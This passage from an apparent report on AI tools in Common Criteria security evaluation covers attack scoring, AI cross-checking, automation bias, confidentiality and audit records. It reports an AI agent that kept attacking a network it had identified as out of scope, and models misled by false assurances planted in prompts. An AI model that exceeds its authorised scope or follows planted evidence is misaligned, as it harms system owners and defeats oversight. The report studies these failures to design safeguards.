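A total of 0 to 9 points means that a Basic attacker can succeed, so the router fails. The attack requires Enhanced-Basic potential at 10 to 13 points and Moderate potential at 14 to 19. If the flaw scores 14 points instead of 5, the router passes and the evaluator records the flaw as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit.

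The CEM's wording favours the lower score. It allows one factor to substitute for another, calls for the less expensive combination, and mentions attack tools made by others that need little expertise. But it dates from 2022 and does not mention AI agents. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, still lists agentic AI as a "new topic" for the experts revising the ratings for software attacks. ICCC's *Panel*, the programme entry for a discussion in Rome in autumn 2026, lists the calculation of attack potential as one of its subjects.

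There is good evidence that AI generally lowers the time and expertise scores. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, retested hacking challenges that had defeated most participants in an earlier study, including technically skilled ones who had eight hours and a 2025 chatbot. Claude Code, an agent that anyone could install, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, expects attackers' capacity to depend on how much model output they can buy rather than how many hackers they employ.

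Neither source is enough to determine the score for a particular router. The challenges had known solutions and no active defenders. The laboratory should measure the effort directly by giving a publicly available agent to someone who does not know about the flaw, and timing several attempts.

The equipment score can still change the verdict. An AI agent on general sale looks like standard equipment, which adds 0 points and leaves the total at 5, a fail. If the attack needs a large amount of computing, the evaluator might class the equipment as specialised and add 4 points, but the total of 9 is still a fail. If the attack also takes ten days instead of four, the total reaches 10 and the router passes. A model that its developer supplies only to selected customers might count as bespoke, a CEM category that covers equipment with controlled distribution. That adds 7 points to the original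 5, so the router passes with 12, at least until a comparable model goes on general sale. The CEM acknowledges that its values have no mathematical proof and may need adjustment, so evaluators should consult the certification body when the verdict depends on one or two points.

Knowledge of the product raises a similar problem. If the laboratory's agent had found the flaw in confidential source code, the evaluator could add 7 points for sensitive knowledge and again reach 12. Before adding them, the evaluator should repeat the search with only the material available to an attacker, because an agent that can reconstruct the program's logic from the firmware may not need the source code.

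Based on the facts in the table, the evaluator should rate the flaw at 5 points, record a fail and send the developer an observation report. If the developer disputes the rating, the ND iTC leaves the decision to the certification body. Once the developer delivers corrected firmware, the evaluator runs the exploit on both the old and new builds. The exploit must still succeed on the old build; if it doesn't, the test may have stopped working. The evaluator then tries variations of the attack on the new build, because a hasty correction may block only the original packet. If the original exploit and all the variations fail on the new build, this flaw no longer prevents a pass.

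If the flaw had been rated at 14 points, it would have stayed in the product and might not have appeared in the ETR. FMV, which runs the Swedish scheme, requires evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only from the next category above the assumed attacker. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, that means Enhanced-Basic but not Moderate. The rule saves paperwork, but it looks risky when better AI tools can move a flaw down two categories within a certificate's lifetime. For products assembled from evaluated components, the CEM tells evaluators to reconsider old vulnerabilities if new technology has made them much easier to exploit. It would be sensible to apply that rule to advances in AI, and to all products.

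### Letting a second AI do the checking

Asking a model to review its own answer works badly, though it is the simplest way to automate all this checking, which laboratories will be tempted to do. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

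A review by a different model finds somewhat more errors than a second review by the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%, but the mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. The study is small, and a program matched the reported errors to the planted ones without anyone checking the matches by hand.

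Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so a laboratory that chooses the two most accurate models may get less independence than it expects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is coincidence, because there are few wrong options. But a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, with 84.3% of questions right compared with 90.5%.

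Adding more checkers cannot overcome a shared blind spot. If a share *p* of the tool's results is correct, and no checker ever catches a share *b* of the wrong ones, the share of correct results among those that survive checking cannot exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If 90% of results are correct and every checker misses the same half of the errors, at most 94.7% of the accepted results will be correct, however many models the laboratory uses.

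The second model can also repeat the first model's error after reading its draft. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of code functions and added false evidence to some of the prompts. False assurances that the code contained a security check made the models more likely to call it safe and less likely to detect real vulnerabilities. Telling the models how to treat the evidence did not reliably help, but verifying the evidence separately did. A first model's confident statement that the router validates the input is the same kind of assurance. The second model should therefore receive the question and the evidence, but not the draft verdict.

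A second AI is still worth using to raise objections. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, although that answer often lost the vote. In one of Agarwal's campaigns, a model from another developer found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that the first model's reviewers had approved. An evaluator should follow up such disagreements, but should not accept agreement between models as a check.

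### When a sample is enough

Suppose a tool has produced 200 results, of which 4 are wrong, and the evaluator rechecks 40 at random. The sample misses all four errors only if they all fall among the 160 unchecked results. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197) ≈ 59%.

The evaluator would have to recheck 105 results to raise this to 95%. If only one result is wrong, a sample of 40 has a 20% chance of including it. Even if the evaluator finds no errors in a sample of 40, up to 12 of the 200 results could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

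The calculation applies only to random samples, and the CEM advises against random sampling. It calls for a sample that represents all the evidence, is justified in size and is ideally chosen by someone other than the evaluator. The laboratory can make the sample both random and representative by dividing the results by type, such as interface or document, and drawing at random within each group. It should take larger samples from the groups with the most serious consequences.

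The CEM distinguishes sporadic errors in a sample, which the evaluator can explain and resolve individually, from systematic errors, which require a correction and a completely new sample. Evaluators should treat an AI tool's error as systematic unless there is good evidence of a one-off cause, because the same prompt produced all the other results.

The CEM also allows sampling only in cases that the methodology identifies, with rare exceptions, and a product's size or complexity does not justify an exception. These rules apply to the developer's evidence, not the output of the laboratory's own tools. But if a tool reads 200 passages and the evaluator looks at only 40, a person has examined just a fifth of the evidence, so a laboratory should not use AI to get around the restriction.

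Sampling is enough when another step would catch an error before it reaches a verdict, or when the evaluator wants to know whether a tool is still working normally. For example, evaluators can sample suggested links between claims and interfaces if they will build the test plan from the full list of interfaces anyway. They can also sample the wording of report chapters that summarise results they have already confirmed.

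Evaluators need to check every AI result that a verdict directly depends on. This includes each vulnerability used to justify a fail, each test used to justify a pass, and each statement in the ETR's rationale that has no other support. For some work units, checking will take as long as doing the work without AI, and the laboratory would do better to use the tool elsewhere.

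## When human review catches AI errors and when it does not

Checking an AI result protects a certificate only if the evaluator notices the result's errors. Competent people often miss them even with the evidence in front of them, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two kinds of resulting error, following wrong advice and missing problems that the tool did not flag. Missed problems are more dangerous for a certificate because they can lead to a wrong pass.

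### Four arrangements called "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least four arrangements, which demand different things of the person.

| Arrangement | Example | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with AI advice | The evaluator analyses the router's design description and consults the tool's list of possible contradictions | The whole task, and also recognise bad advice |
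| Approving AI drafts | The tool writes the rationale for a work unit and the evaluator signs it off | Find errors and gaps in text that reads well |
| Reviewing a sample | The evaluator rechecks 40 of the tool's 200 results | Choose the sample fairly and judge what it implies for the other 160 |
| Watching for alarms | An agent attacks the router overnight and the evaluator steps in if it reports trouble | Stay alert, understand the situation quickly and notice trouble that the agent does not report |

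Further down the table, the person does less of the work and so knows less about the product when something goes wrong. An evaluator who has read the design description may notice a bad suggestion, but one who has only watched an agent's status messages has little to compare them with.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 study of people supervising AI agents, found that the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong on one task, 5 of 10 on another and 10 of 12 on a third. Many participants looked mainly at the final result and ignored the record of how the agent had reached it.

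### What the experiments found

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

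*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved diagnoses, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

Code review is closer to a laboratory's work. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed 12 small programs containing 48 planted defects. They reviewed some programs from scratch and others starting from a review written by GPT-4. Either way, they found a median of 50% of the planted defects, although the GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% of them on average. The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised but added few of the planted defects that it had missed. With the GPT-4 review they reported more minor issues, but they were no more confident and saved no time. GPT-4 is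 old, and a newer model would probably find more defects, but that would not by itself make people better at finding the rest.

Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, gained much more from AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 participants, in 20 matched pairs, eight hours to attack the same network. Those with an AI agent averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without. For serious findings, the averages were 9.4 and 4.1.

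But expert assessors also rejected more of the AI group's candidate findings (25.5%) than of the other group's (about 19%). One report attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine. Another described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account.

Two of the sessions are especially relevant to searches that find nothing. In one, the model reported that it had exhausted its attack paths. The tester told it to search more widely, and it eventually broke into the internal network. In the other, the tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

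*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on document checking, in which 2,784 people checked emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correction themselves. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. The participants were paid online workers with no professional stake in the result, so the findings may not carry over fully to evaluators.

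There is some evidence that experts are less prone to automation bias when they do realistic tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own work, and the bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks. Evaluators may therefore do better than online workers. However, the radiologists were also experts, and many of them still followed wrong suggestions.

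### When the tool and the reviewer miss the same defects

Suppose a tool misses 10% of defects and a reviewer misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the share that escapes both is

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%.

If the reviewer misses 70% of the defects that the tool missed, the share is

0.10 × 0.70 = 7%.

Suppose an AI tool misses 10% of defects and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of defects escape both. If the reviewer instead misses 70% of the defects the tool missed and about 14% of the rest, the reviewer's overall miss rate is still 20%, but 7% of defects escape both. A laboratory that measures its tool and its evaluators separately cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to test them together.

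Both results also depend on the reviewer accepting every correct warning. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 5% of the tool's correct warnings, another 4.5% of defects escape (0.90 × 0.05). In the worse case, the total is then 11.5%, more than the tool would have missed on its own. Reviewers are more likely to dismiss correct warnings when there are many false alarms, because they learn to ignore warnings.

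The code-review experiment gives a rough idea of how much AI and human misses can overlap. The AI reviews missed 58% of the planted defects. Developers who started from those reviews ended up with about 50% of all defects, which means they missed about 86% of what the AI had missed. Developers working without AI missed about half of all defects. If those starting from the AI reviews had also found half of what the AI missed, the combined total would have been 71%. The 86% is approximate because the calculation mixes means and medians, but it is far above the roughly 50% expected if the developers' misses were independent of the AI's.

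Human reviewers may miss the same defects as the AI because some defects are hard for everyone to find, and because an AI draft steers people's attention. Tufano and colleagues found evidence of steering. Developers commented on 484 different lines of code across all their reviews without AI, but on only 371 with the AI review, and they tended to stay near the lines it mentioned. Having people review the material before they see the AI draft can reduce steering. Defects that are hard for everyone to find require another method, such as a physical measurement or a formal check.

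Human reviewers may add most by looking for what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

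### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Tufano and colleagues recommend using an AI review only after the manual one, although they did not test that order. For the router, the evaluator would list the interfaces that enforce each claim, save the list, and only then open the tool's version. However, people can become attached to their first answer, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns, so it seems sensible to have the evaluator resolve every difference between the two lists by checking the evidence again.

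Planted errors are useful mainly for measuring how well evaluators catch the tool's mistakes. The most useful test removes a correct warning from the tool's output and checks whether the evaluator finds the defect anyway. This directly measures the 70% in the calculation above. Evaluators should know that such tests take place, and someone has to restore the warning before the evaluator assigns a verdict. It is less clear whether expecting planted errors makes people more careful, because the experiment with physicians measured only how many errors they caught.

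A workload limit is well founded, but nobody has established what it should be. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's review of aviation, medical and military studies, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental load is high. AI can add to that load. In the penetration-testing experiment, the assessors had to judge 411 candidate findings from the AI group and 139 from the other group, and the AI group's evidence was scattered across 2,250 files. A laboratory could set its own limit by comparing how many removed warnings evaluators catch on busy and quiet days.

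Requiring reasons can backfire if only one answer needs them. If an evaluator can accept a draft with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the form encourages acceptance, much as the extra work of correcting did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Accepting should take at least as much effort as rejecting. Evaluators may start writing free-text reasons by rote, so it is better to ask for something they can only supply after looking, such as the passage that comes closest to contradicting the draft. Bonuses for accuracy are not an obvious substitute, since they had no consistent effect in the same experiment.

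An AI's explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A precise citation, which an evaluator can check quickly, is therefore more useful than a longer argument.

A second reviewer helps only if that person can find what the first one missed. In the example where 7% of defects escape, a second reviewer who catches 80% of those reduces the share to 1.4%, while one who catches 30% leaves 4.9%. Two people who start from the same AI draft are likely to miss what it omits. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between reviewers may overstate quality when all of them have seen the same suggestions.

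The second reviewer should therefore work from the evidence, without seeing the draft. The penetration testers without AI found far less overall, but they made 16 findings that nobody in the AI group made, including ten rated high and one critical. Two testers without AI entered the internal network through a gateway that no AI-assisted tester managed to exploit. Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who got into that network, 12 came in through the same application.

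Human supervisors need the authority to stop the work, but that authority is a weak safeguard on its own. Yu and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 testers who used AI attacked or scanned systems outside the authorised scope, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not, although a person was in charge of every session. In one case, the model listed an unauthorised network among its options and the tester selected it. The model treated the selection as permission and continued even after identifying the network as out of scope.

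A person can't stop an action that they don't notice or understand in time, so Yu and colleagues recommend technical barriers. A laboratory can put the router and the agent on an isolated network, so that the agent cannot reach the developer's servers no matter what the evaluator approves. Evaluators also need the authority to withhold a verdict when the client is pressing for one, though no experiment has tested whether they use it.

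### Whether full checking cancels the saving

It is partly right to object that a laboratory has no reason to buy an AI tool if evaluators must repeat the tool's work to check it. In the code-review experiment, developers took an average of 42 minutes without AI and 56 minutes with it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) also cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many AI comments but took longer on average to close each change.

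The time AI saves depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. The saving is large when the AI reports a contradiction that might have taken a day to find, but small when it reports that there are none, because a laboratory that wants to rely on that report still has to do most of the reading.

Whether a full check is worth its cost also depends on the cost of an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a draft with nine figures, each of which takes three minutes to look up, where an error that escapes costs ten hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes and an error costs 600, so a full check pays if the chance of an error exceeds

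27 / 600 = 4.5%.

In the accompanying test, an AI reviewer caught 32% of defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The reviewer therefore missed more than half of the defective drafts when it made only one or three lookups, though human reviewers may choose their lookups differently.

An error in a certificate could create far more work. If a wrong pass leads to 1,000 hours of other people's work on recalls, updates and recertification, the break-even point falls to 0.045%. But the laboratory spends the 27 minutes on checking, while customers and the developer bear most of the consequences of a wrong pass. A laboratory that considers only its own interests will check too little, so the certification body has good reason to set the minimum itself.

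A simulation of benefit payments supports keeping some ordinary human review of items that an AI tool has passed, rather than reviewing only those it flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged all the errors it was able to detect, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 met it by also reviewing some cases in the ordinary way. When the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. These results depend on assumed error rates.

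AI may therefore improve the quality of an evaluation more than it lowers the price. The penetration testers found nearly three times as much with AI as without it in the same eight hours. A laboratory could likewise keep the evaluator's hours unchanged and use AI to search further, although this is harder to sell to a client who wants a cheaper certificate.

### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer who can only judge whether a report reads well will not catch a wrong pass verdict that has a convincing rationale. ISO/IEC 19896-3, the standard for evaluators' competence, already requires more. Its second edition, published in November 2025, reworks the requirements for evaluators and adds new ones for the people who review their work. According to its introduction, evaluators have to define and run tests for the particular product as well as apply ready-made ones.

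The draft that ISO/IEC circulated in December 2024 requires every evaluator to know the evaluation process, the laboratory's approved methods, mechanisms of attack, attack potential, cryptography and security testing. Evaluators must also know the types of technology they are authorised to work on, including the usual security architectures. Someone authorised for network devices would know that a router normally has more than one management interface, and so could notice when a tool's map shows only one.

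None of the headings in the published edition deals with AI tools, so a laboratory has to add some requirements of its own. Reviewers should know which uses the laboratory has validated, which kinds of defect the tool tends to miss, and how to read its logs. They should also be able to do the task without the tool. UKAS likewise expects staff to be able to detect an AI system's errors.

A competence framework called CCTQ is also under development. ICCC scheduled a progress report by Wang Junhao of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency for autumn 2026. The report's title describes the framework as a harmonised approach for evaluators and certifiers, which could make it easier for one country to trust another's reviewers. The title does not indicate whether the framework will cover the use of AI.

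Training and selection probably help people catch AI errors, within limits. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on identifying aircraft with AI advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, and the experiment did not test whether people notice what the AI leaves out.

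Scepticism about AI can also bias reviewers. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written repairs for each of four vulnerabilities, then falsely told them that a person had written one of the repairs. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human repair. An evaluator with the same prejudice might dismiss correct warnings from an AI tool. Laboratories should select reviewers by how well they separate right results from wrong ones, which a test set can measure, rather than by their opinion of AI.

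### Whether evaluators will lose the skills that checking requires

Evaluators learn their work largely by doing it. A junior evaluator who has read fifty functional specifications knows where developers tend to be vague. If a tool reads the specifications first and the junior evaluator only confirms what it flags, he or she may never develop that knowledge. ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, which announces a panel in Rome in autumn 2026, lists a potential loss of evaluators' skills among the risks of AI but gives no evidence that it has happened.

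Research in other fields makes the fear plausible. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which people who received fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Neither finding comes from security evaluators. Some skills could also improve if AI takes over routine reading and leaves evaluators more time for penetration tests.

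A laboratory might not notice a decline in its evaluators' skills, because results stay good as long as the AI tool works. The decline would show only when the tool fails or the product is unfamiliar, which is when the laboratory most needs those skills. Evaluators should therefore do a regular share of work units without AI, and the laboratory should test them on planted defects at least once a year. The same test shows how often evaluators miss defects, which the laboratory needs to know to judge the tool.

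A similar duty is emerging for bodies that will assess connected products under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. According to CADE's *ENISA outlines competence requirements for Cyber Resilience Act notified bodies*, the EU's cybersecurity agency advises authorities to examine both whether these bodies have qualified staff at the start and how they keep skills current.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires human oversight of laboratory tools

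Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (automation bias). For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

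Article 14 probably does not cover a tool that reads Security Targets or tests routers. It applies only to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of certain regulated products and the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Evaluating IT products is not on that list. The laboratory's document checker does not become high-risk just because the product being evaluated is high-risk, as a face recognition product may be. However, if the laboratory extended the tool with the intention of monitoring and evaluating its evaluators' performance, the tool could fall under the employment heading.

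As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the uses in Annex III from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on the article should check which date is in force.

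## Confidential evidence and the record of AI use

The laboratory has to give a model both the router's design description and its Security Target before the model can compare them. The certification body will publish the Security Target, but the design description is a trade secret. The laboratory may also hold source code, details of the developer's sites, its own test notes, and records of flaws that the developer has not yet fixed.

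Details of unrepaired flaws would do the most damage if they leaked to an attacker. If an AI agent breaks into the router, the agent's log contains working instructions for the attack. The European Commission's EUCC regulation requires certification bodies to leave out how to exploit a vulnerability when they report it to the national authority. A laboratory that runs the agent on an AI company's servers therefore gives that company more detail than the national authority normally receives.

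### Three places to run the model

A laboratory can send its prompts to the provider's servers, run a model in a private cloud (rented computers reserved for its use), or install one on its own machines.

| | Provider's servers | Private cloud | Laboratory's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else could see the evidence | The provider, its contractors, anyone who breaks in | The cloud operator, unless the hardware shuts it out | Anyone who breaks into the laboratory |
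| Model strength | Usually the highest | High if the operator offers commercial models | Limited to models that the laboratory can download and its hardware can run |
| Control over versions | The provider changes and retires them | Full for downloaded models, partial for commercial ones | Full |
| Cost | Low at first, rises with use | Rent, often even when the computers are idle | High purchase price, then electricity and maintenance |

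Galois' *Privacy vs Power*, an account of a project for a government contractor, points out that the most powerful models generally run in the cloud, where the host can read and store whatever it receives. How long the host keeps the data depends on the product and the contract. According to a guide from Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in that US state, the provider typically decides this for public and consumer tools, while the customer decides for business tools. Even when the customer decides, a tool may keep data in several layers, each with its own retention period, so deleting a conversation from the screen may leave copies elsewhere. Illinois ARDC also advises lawyers to look at the technical safeguards and not to assume that a paid version is secure, which is also good advice for laboratories.

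A private cloud can reduce this exposure through confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's data encrypted so that the operator cannot read it. The customer verifies which software is running before sending the data. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the main processor encrypts the data again before passing it to the graphics processor, which decrypts it only after its own secure components have verified the environment. A white paper by Anthropic proposes protecting the provider's model in the same way, so a laboratory could in principle use a commercial model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The laboratory would still have to trust the hardware, and TPM-FAIL shows that certified security hardware can leak secrets.

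Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Air-gapping is the safest choice for source code and exploits, but it may limit a laboratory to a weaker tool. In the RecPlast test, the downloadable model gpt-oss-120b did clearly worse than GPT-4.1, which laboratories cannot download, although neither was good enough to rely on. A laboratory should compare current models on its own test set before accepting or rejecting a local one.

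Cost alone will rarely justify buying hardware. If a server costs €60,000 and a hosted model costs €400 per evaluation (both figures are invented), the laboratory needs 150 evaluations to recover the purchase price. Agents that search for days could change this calculation.

The laboratory could use the strongest hosted model for published Protection Profiles and vulnerability reports, and a local model for design documents and code. It would still have to be careful about what it asks the hosted model, because asking how to exploit a particular error in a particular router discloses the flaw even if no document is attached.

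### Local models and isolated design sites

At the Rome conference in September 2026, Lee Yang Peng of DACTA spoke about running models locally. The abstract, ICCC's *Using Local LLMs and RAG to Support Secure Cybersecurity Certification Workflows* (2026), announces a demonstration of how to install a model, load certification documents into a searchable store and query them. The method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), retrieves relevant passages for the model and is also used by the tool for German security audits. The abstract presents this as an accessible way to experiment but gives no accuracy figures. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025) explores a similar set-up for forestry machines, using local models such as Llama 2, and warns that people must supervise the models closely so that organisations do not bypass expert review.

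Retrieval has an advantage over training a model on client documents because the laboratory can delete a client's files from the store when a contract ends, but cannot reliably remove what a model has learned from them. However, a single store for all clients could return one manufacturer's design during a competitor's evaluation. Each evaluation therefore needs its own store, accessible only to the people working on it.

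Dan O'Loughlin of the chipmaker Qualcomm was due to speak on the same day about products that need the highest assurance. ICCC's *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (2026), the abstract of his talk, warns that European site security rules require such strict isolation of the most sensitive assets that they effectively prohibit cloud services and advanced AI tools, and that evaluators urgently need large cloud models. The talk was to cover how to verify that a cloud environment is trustworthy and how to control data passing both ways between it and an isolated network.

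These rules apply to developers. *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out what a developer must do to protect its sites and what an evaluator must be able to verify there. The final text of version 2 dates from December 2025. The rules do not directly govern the laboratory's own computers, but a chipmaker that has to isolate a design at its own site can hardly let the laboratory upload it to a public service. The conflict Qualcomm describes is real, although the company has an interest in looser rules.

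### What atsec decided in 2023

In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, the evaluation laboratory atsec published *Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation, Validation, Testing and Certification*. The paper rules out entering any client information into publicly available AI tools, because doing so would break confidentiality agreements and the laboratory would have to assume that the information had become public. atsec doubted that removing names would stop a model from identifying the client and product, and expected the editing to take longer than writing the text by hand.

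The policy also holds evaluators responsible for their work products, and quality assurance does not accept a tool as an excuse for an error. At the time, atsec expected AI to help with code reviews and penetration tests but knew of no suitable tools that could run in a controlled, isolated environment. Such tools now exist, which largely removes the practical obstacle, but the reasons for protecting client data still apply. The company does not appear to have published a newer policy. Its US managing director, Yi Mao, was listed for the Rome panel on AI in evaluation, and the ICCC announcement of the panel lists data protection among the risks. Anyone hiring a laboratory today should ask for its current rules in writing.

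In the same article, atsec argues that developers should use these tools themselves to search for flaws, while the laboratory verifies that the search is effective. This is another way to keep source code at the developer's site. But the developer could discard unwelcome results, so evaluators would need to watch some runs or plant flaws and check whether the tool finds them.

### What confidentiality rules require

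Laboratories must protect client information under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC TS 23532-1, its supplement for Common Criteria work. Under the supplement, they must have procedures that protect proprietary information from outsiders and from staff who do not need to know it. They must also have a security manual and a named person responsible for security. *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024), a set of slides by an assessor at Spain's accreditation body, lists both among the points for assessing a laboratory, along with isolated networks and secured communications.

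Network isolation could be a problem for agents whose models run on a provider's servers. The supplement requires effective isolation of the networks used for testing and vulnerability assessment, so that nothing outside influences the results, but these agents receive every command from outside. A laboratory can avoid the problem by running the model locally. If it uses a hosted model, it might argue that a tightly filtered connection is isolated enough, though it should get that argument accepted before the evaluation starts.

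The EUCC regulation also requires laboratories, certification bodies and authorities to protect business secrets with suitable technical and organisational measures. It entitles evaluators to source code where necessary, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. ENISA's (2024) interpretation of ISO/IEC 17025 for EUCC laboratories applies to accreditations issued or reviewed after 8 July 2025.

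UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, applies the existing duties to AI. It holds the laboratory responsible, through legally enforceable commitments, for information it shares with an AI provider, and warns that sharing may breach earlier confidentiality agreements. Laboratories should also tell clients in advance which information they intend to use in large datasets for training or operating AI systems. If the contract allows the laboratory to use the router's source code only for this evaluation, the laboratory still needs the client's consent to train a model on the code, even after giving notice.

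It is less clear whether an AI provider counts as a subcontractor. *Licensing of Evaluation Facilities* (2021), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, requires a laboratory to notify CSEC before a subcontractor performs evaluation activities. The subcontractor must sign confidentiality agreements with the laboratory and, if necessary, the sponsor. The rules also restrict which evaluation activities may take place outside Sweden. They do not mention hosted models, but a provider whose servers run a vulnerability search for the laboratory looks much like a subcontractor, possibly one in another country. A cautious laboratory would notify the certification body and state in the client's contract who the provider is, where its servers are, how long it keeps the data and whether it uses the data for training.

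Laboratories' own security may also be examined more closely. ICCC scheduled a talk by Peter van Swieten of the Dutch certification authority on whether the Common Criteria could be used to show that laboratories and certification bodies are secure enough.

### What the record has to contain

ISO/IEC 17025 already requires technical records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work, with corrections traceable to the original. For an AI-assisted verdict, a third party needs to know what the model received, what it produced and what the evaluator did with that output. The invented example below covers ATE_IND.2-7, the work unit in which the laboratory documents its own tests.

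| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | ATE_IND.2-7, test 14: router rejects a certificate chain with a broken link |
| Evidence | Firmware 4.1.2, Security Target 1.3, functional specification 2.0, with the hash of each file |
| Model and version | Downloaded model, file hash 9f3c…, on laboratory server 2 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 41, one run |
| Prompt | Test-writing template, version 5; full text attached |
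| Retrieved passages | Security Target 6.1; functional specification 4.2 and 4.5; full text attached |
| Tool calls | Read two files; created three certificates; no connection to the router |
| Raw output | Test description and script, stored unchanged |
| Human changes | Script used an expired certificate. Evaluator replaced it with a valid one, broke the link in the chain and added a control test. Both versions attached |
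| Approver and time | Evaluator K. L., 12 November 2026, 14:20 |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It lets a reviewer confirm that the attached specification is the one the model received. A laboratory that keeps both the files and their hashes could replace them together, so it is better to deposit the hashes with someone else, such as the certification body, when the work is done.

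The list of retrieved passages should include passages the model did not cite. If the tool missed a contradiction in an appendix, the reviewer can then see whether the search failed to return the appendix or the model did not flag the contradiction. The evaluator should also mark the passages that support the decision, because the full list may be long. Ahola and colleagues found that the evidence their tool recommended was usually relevant but often more extensive and detailed than necessary.

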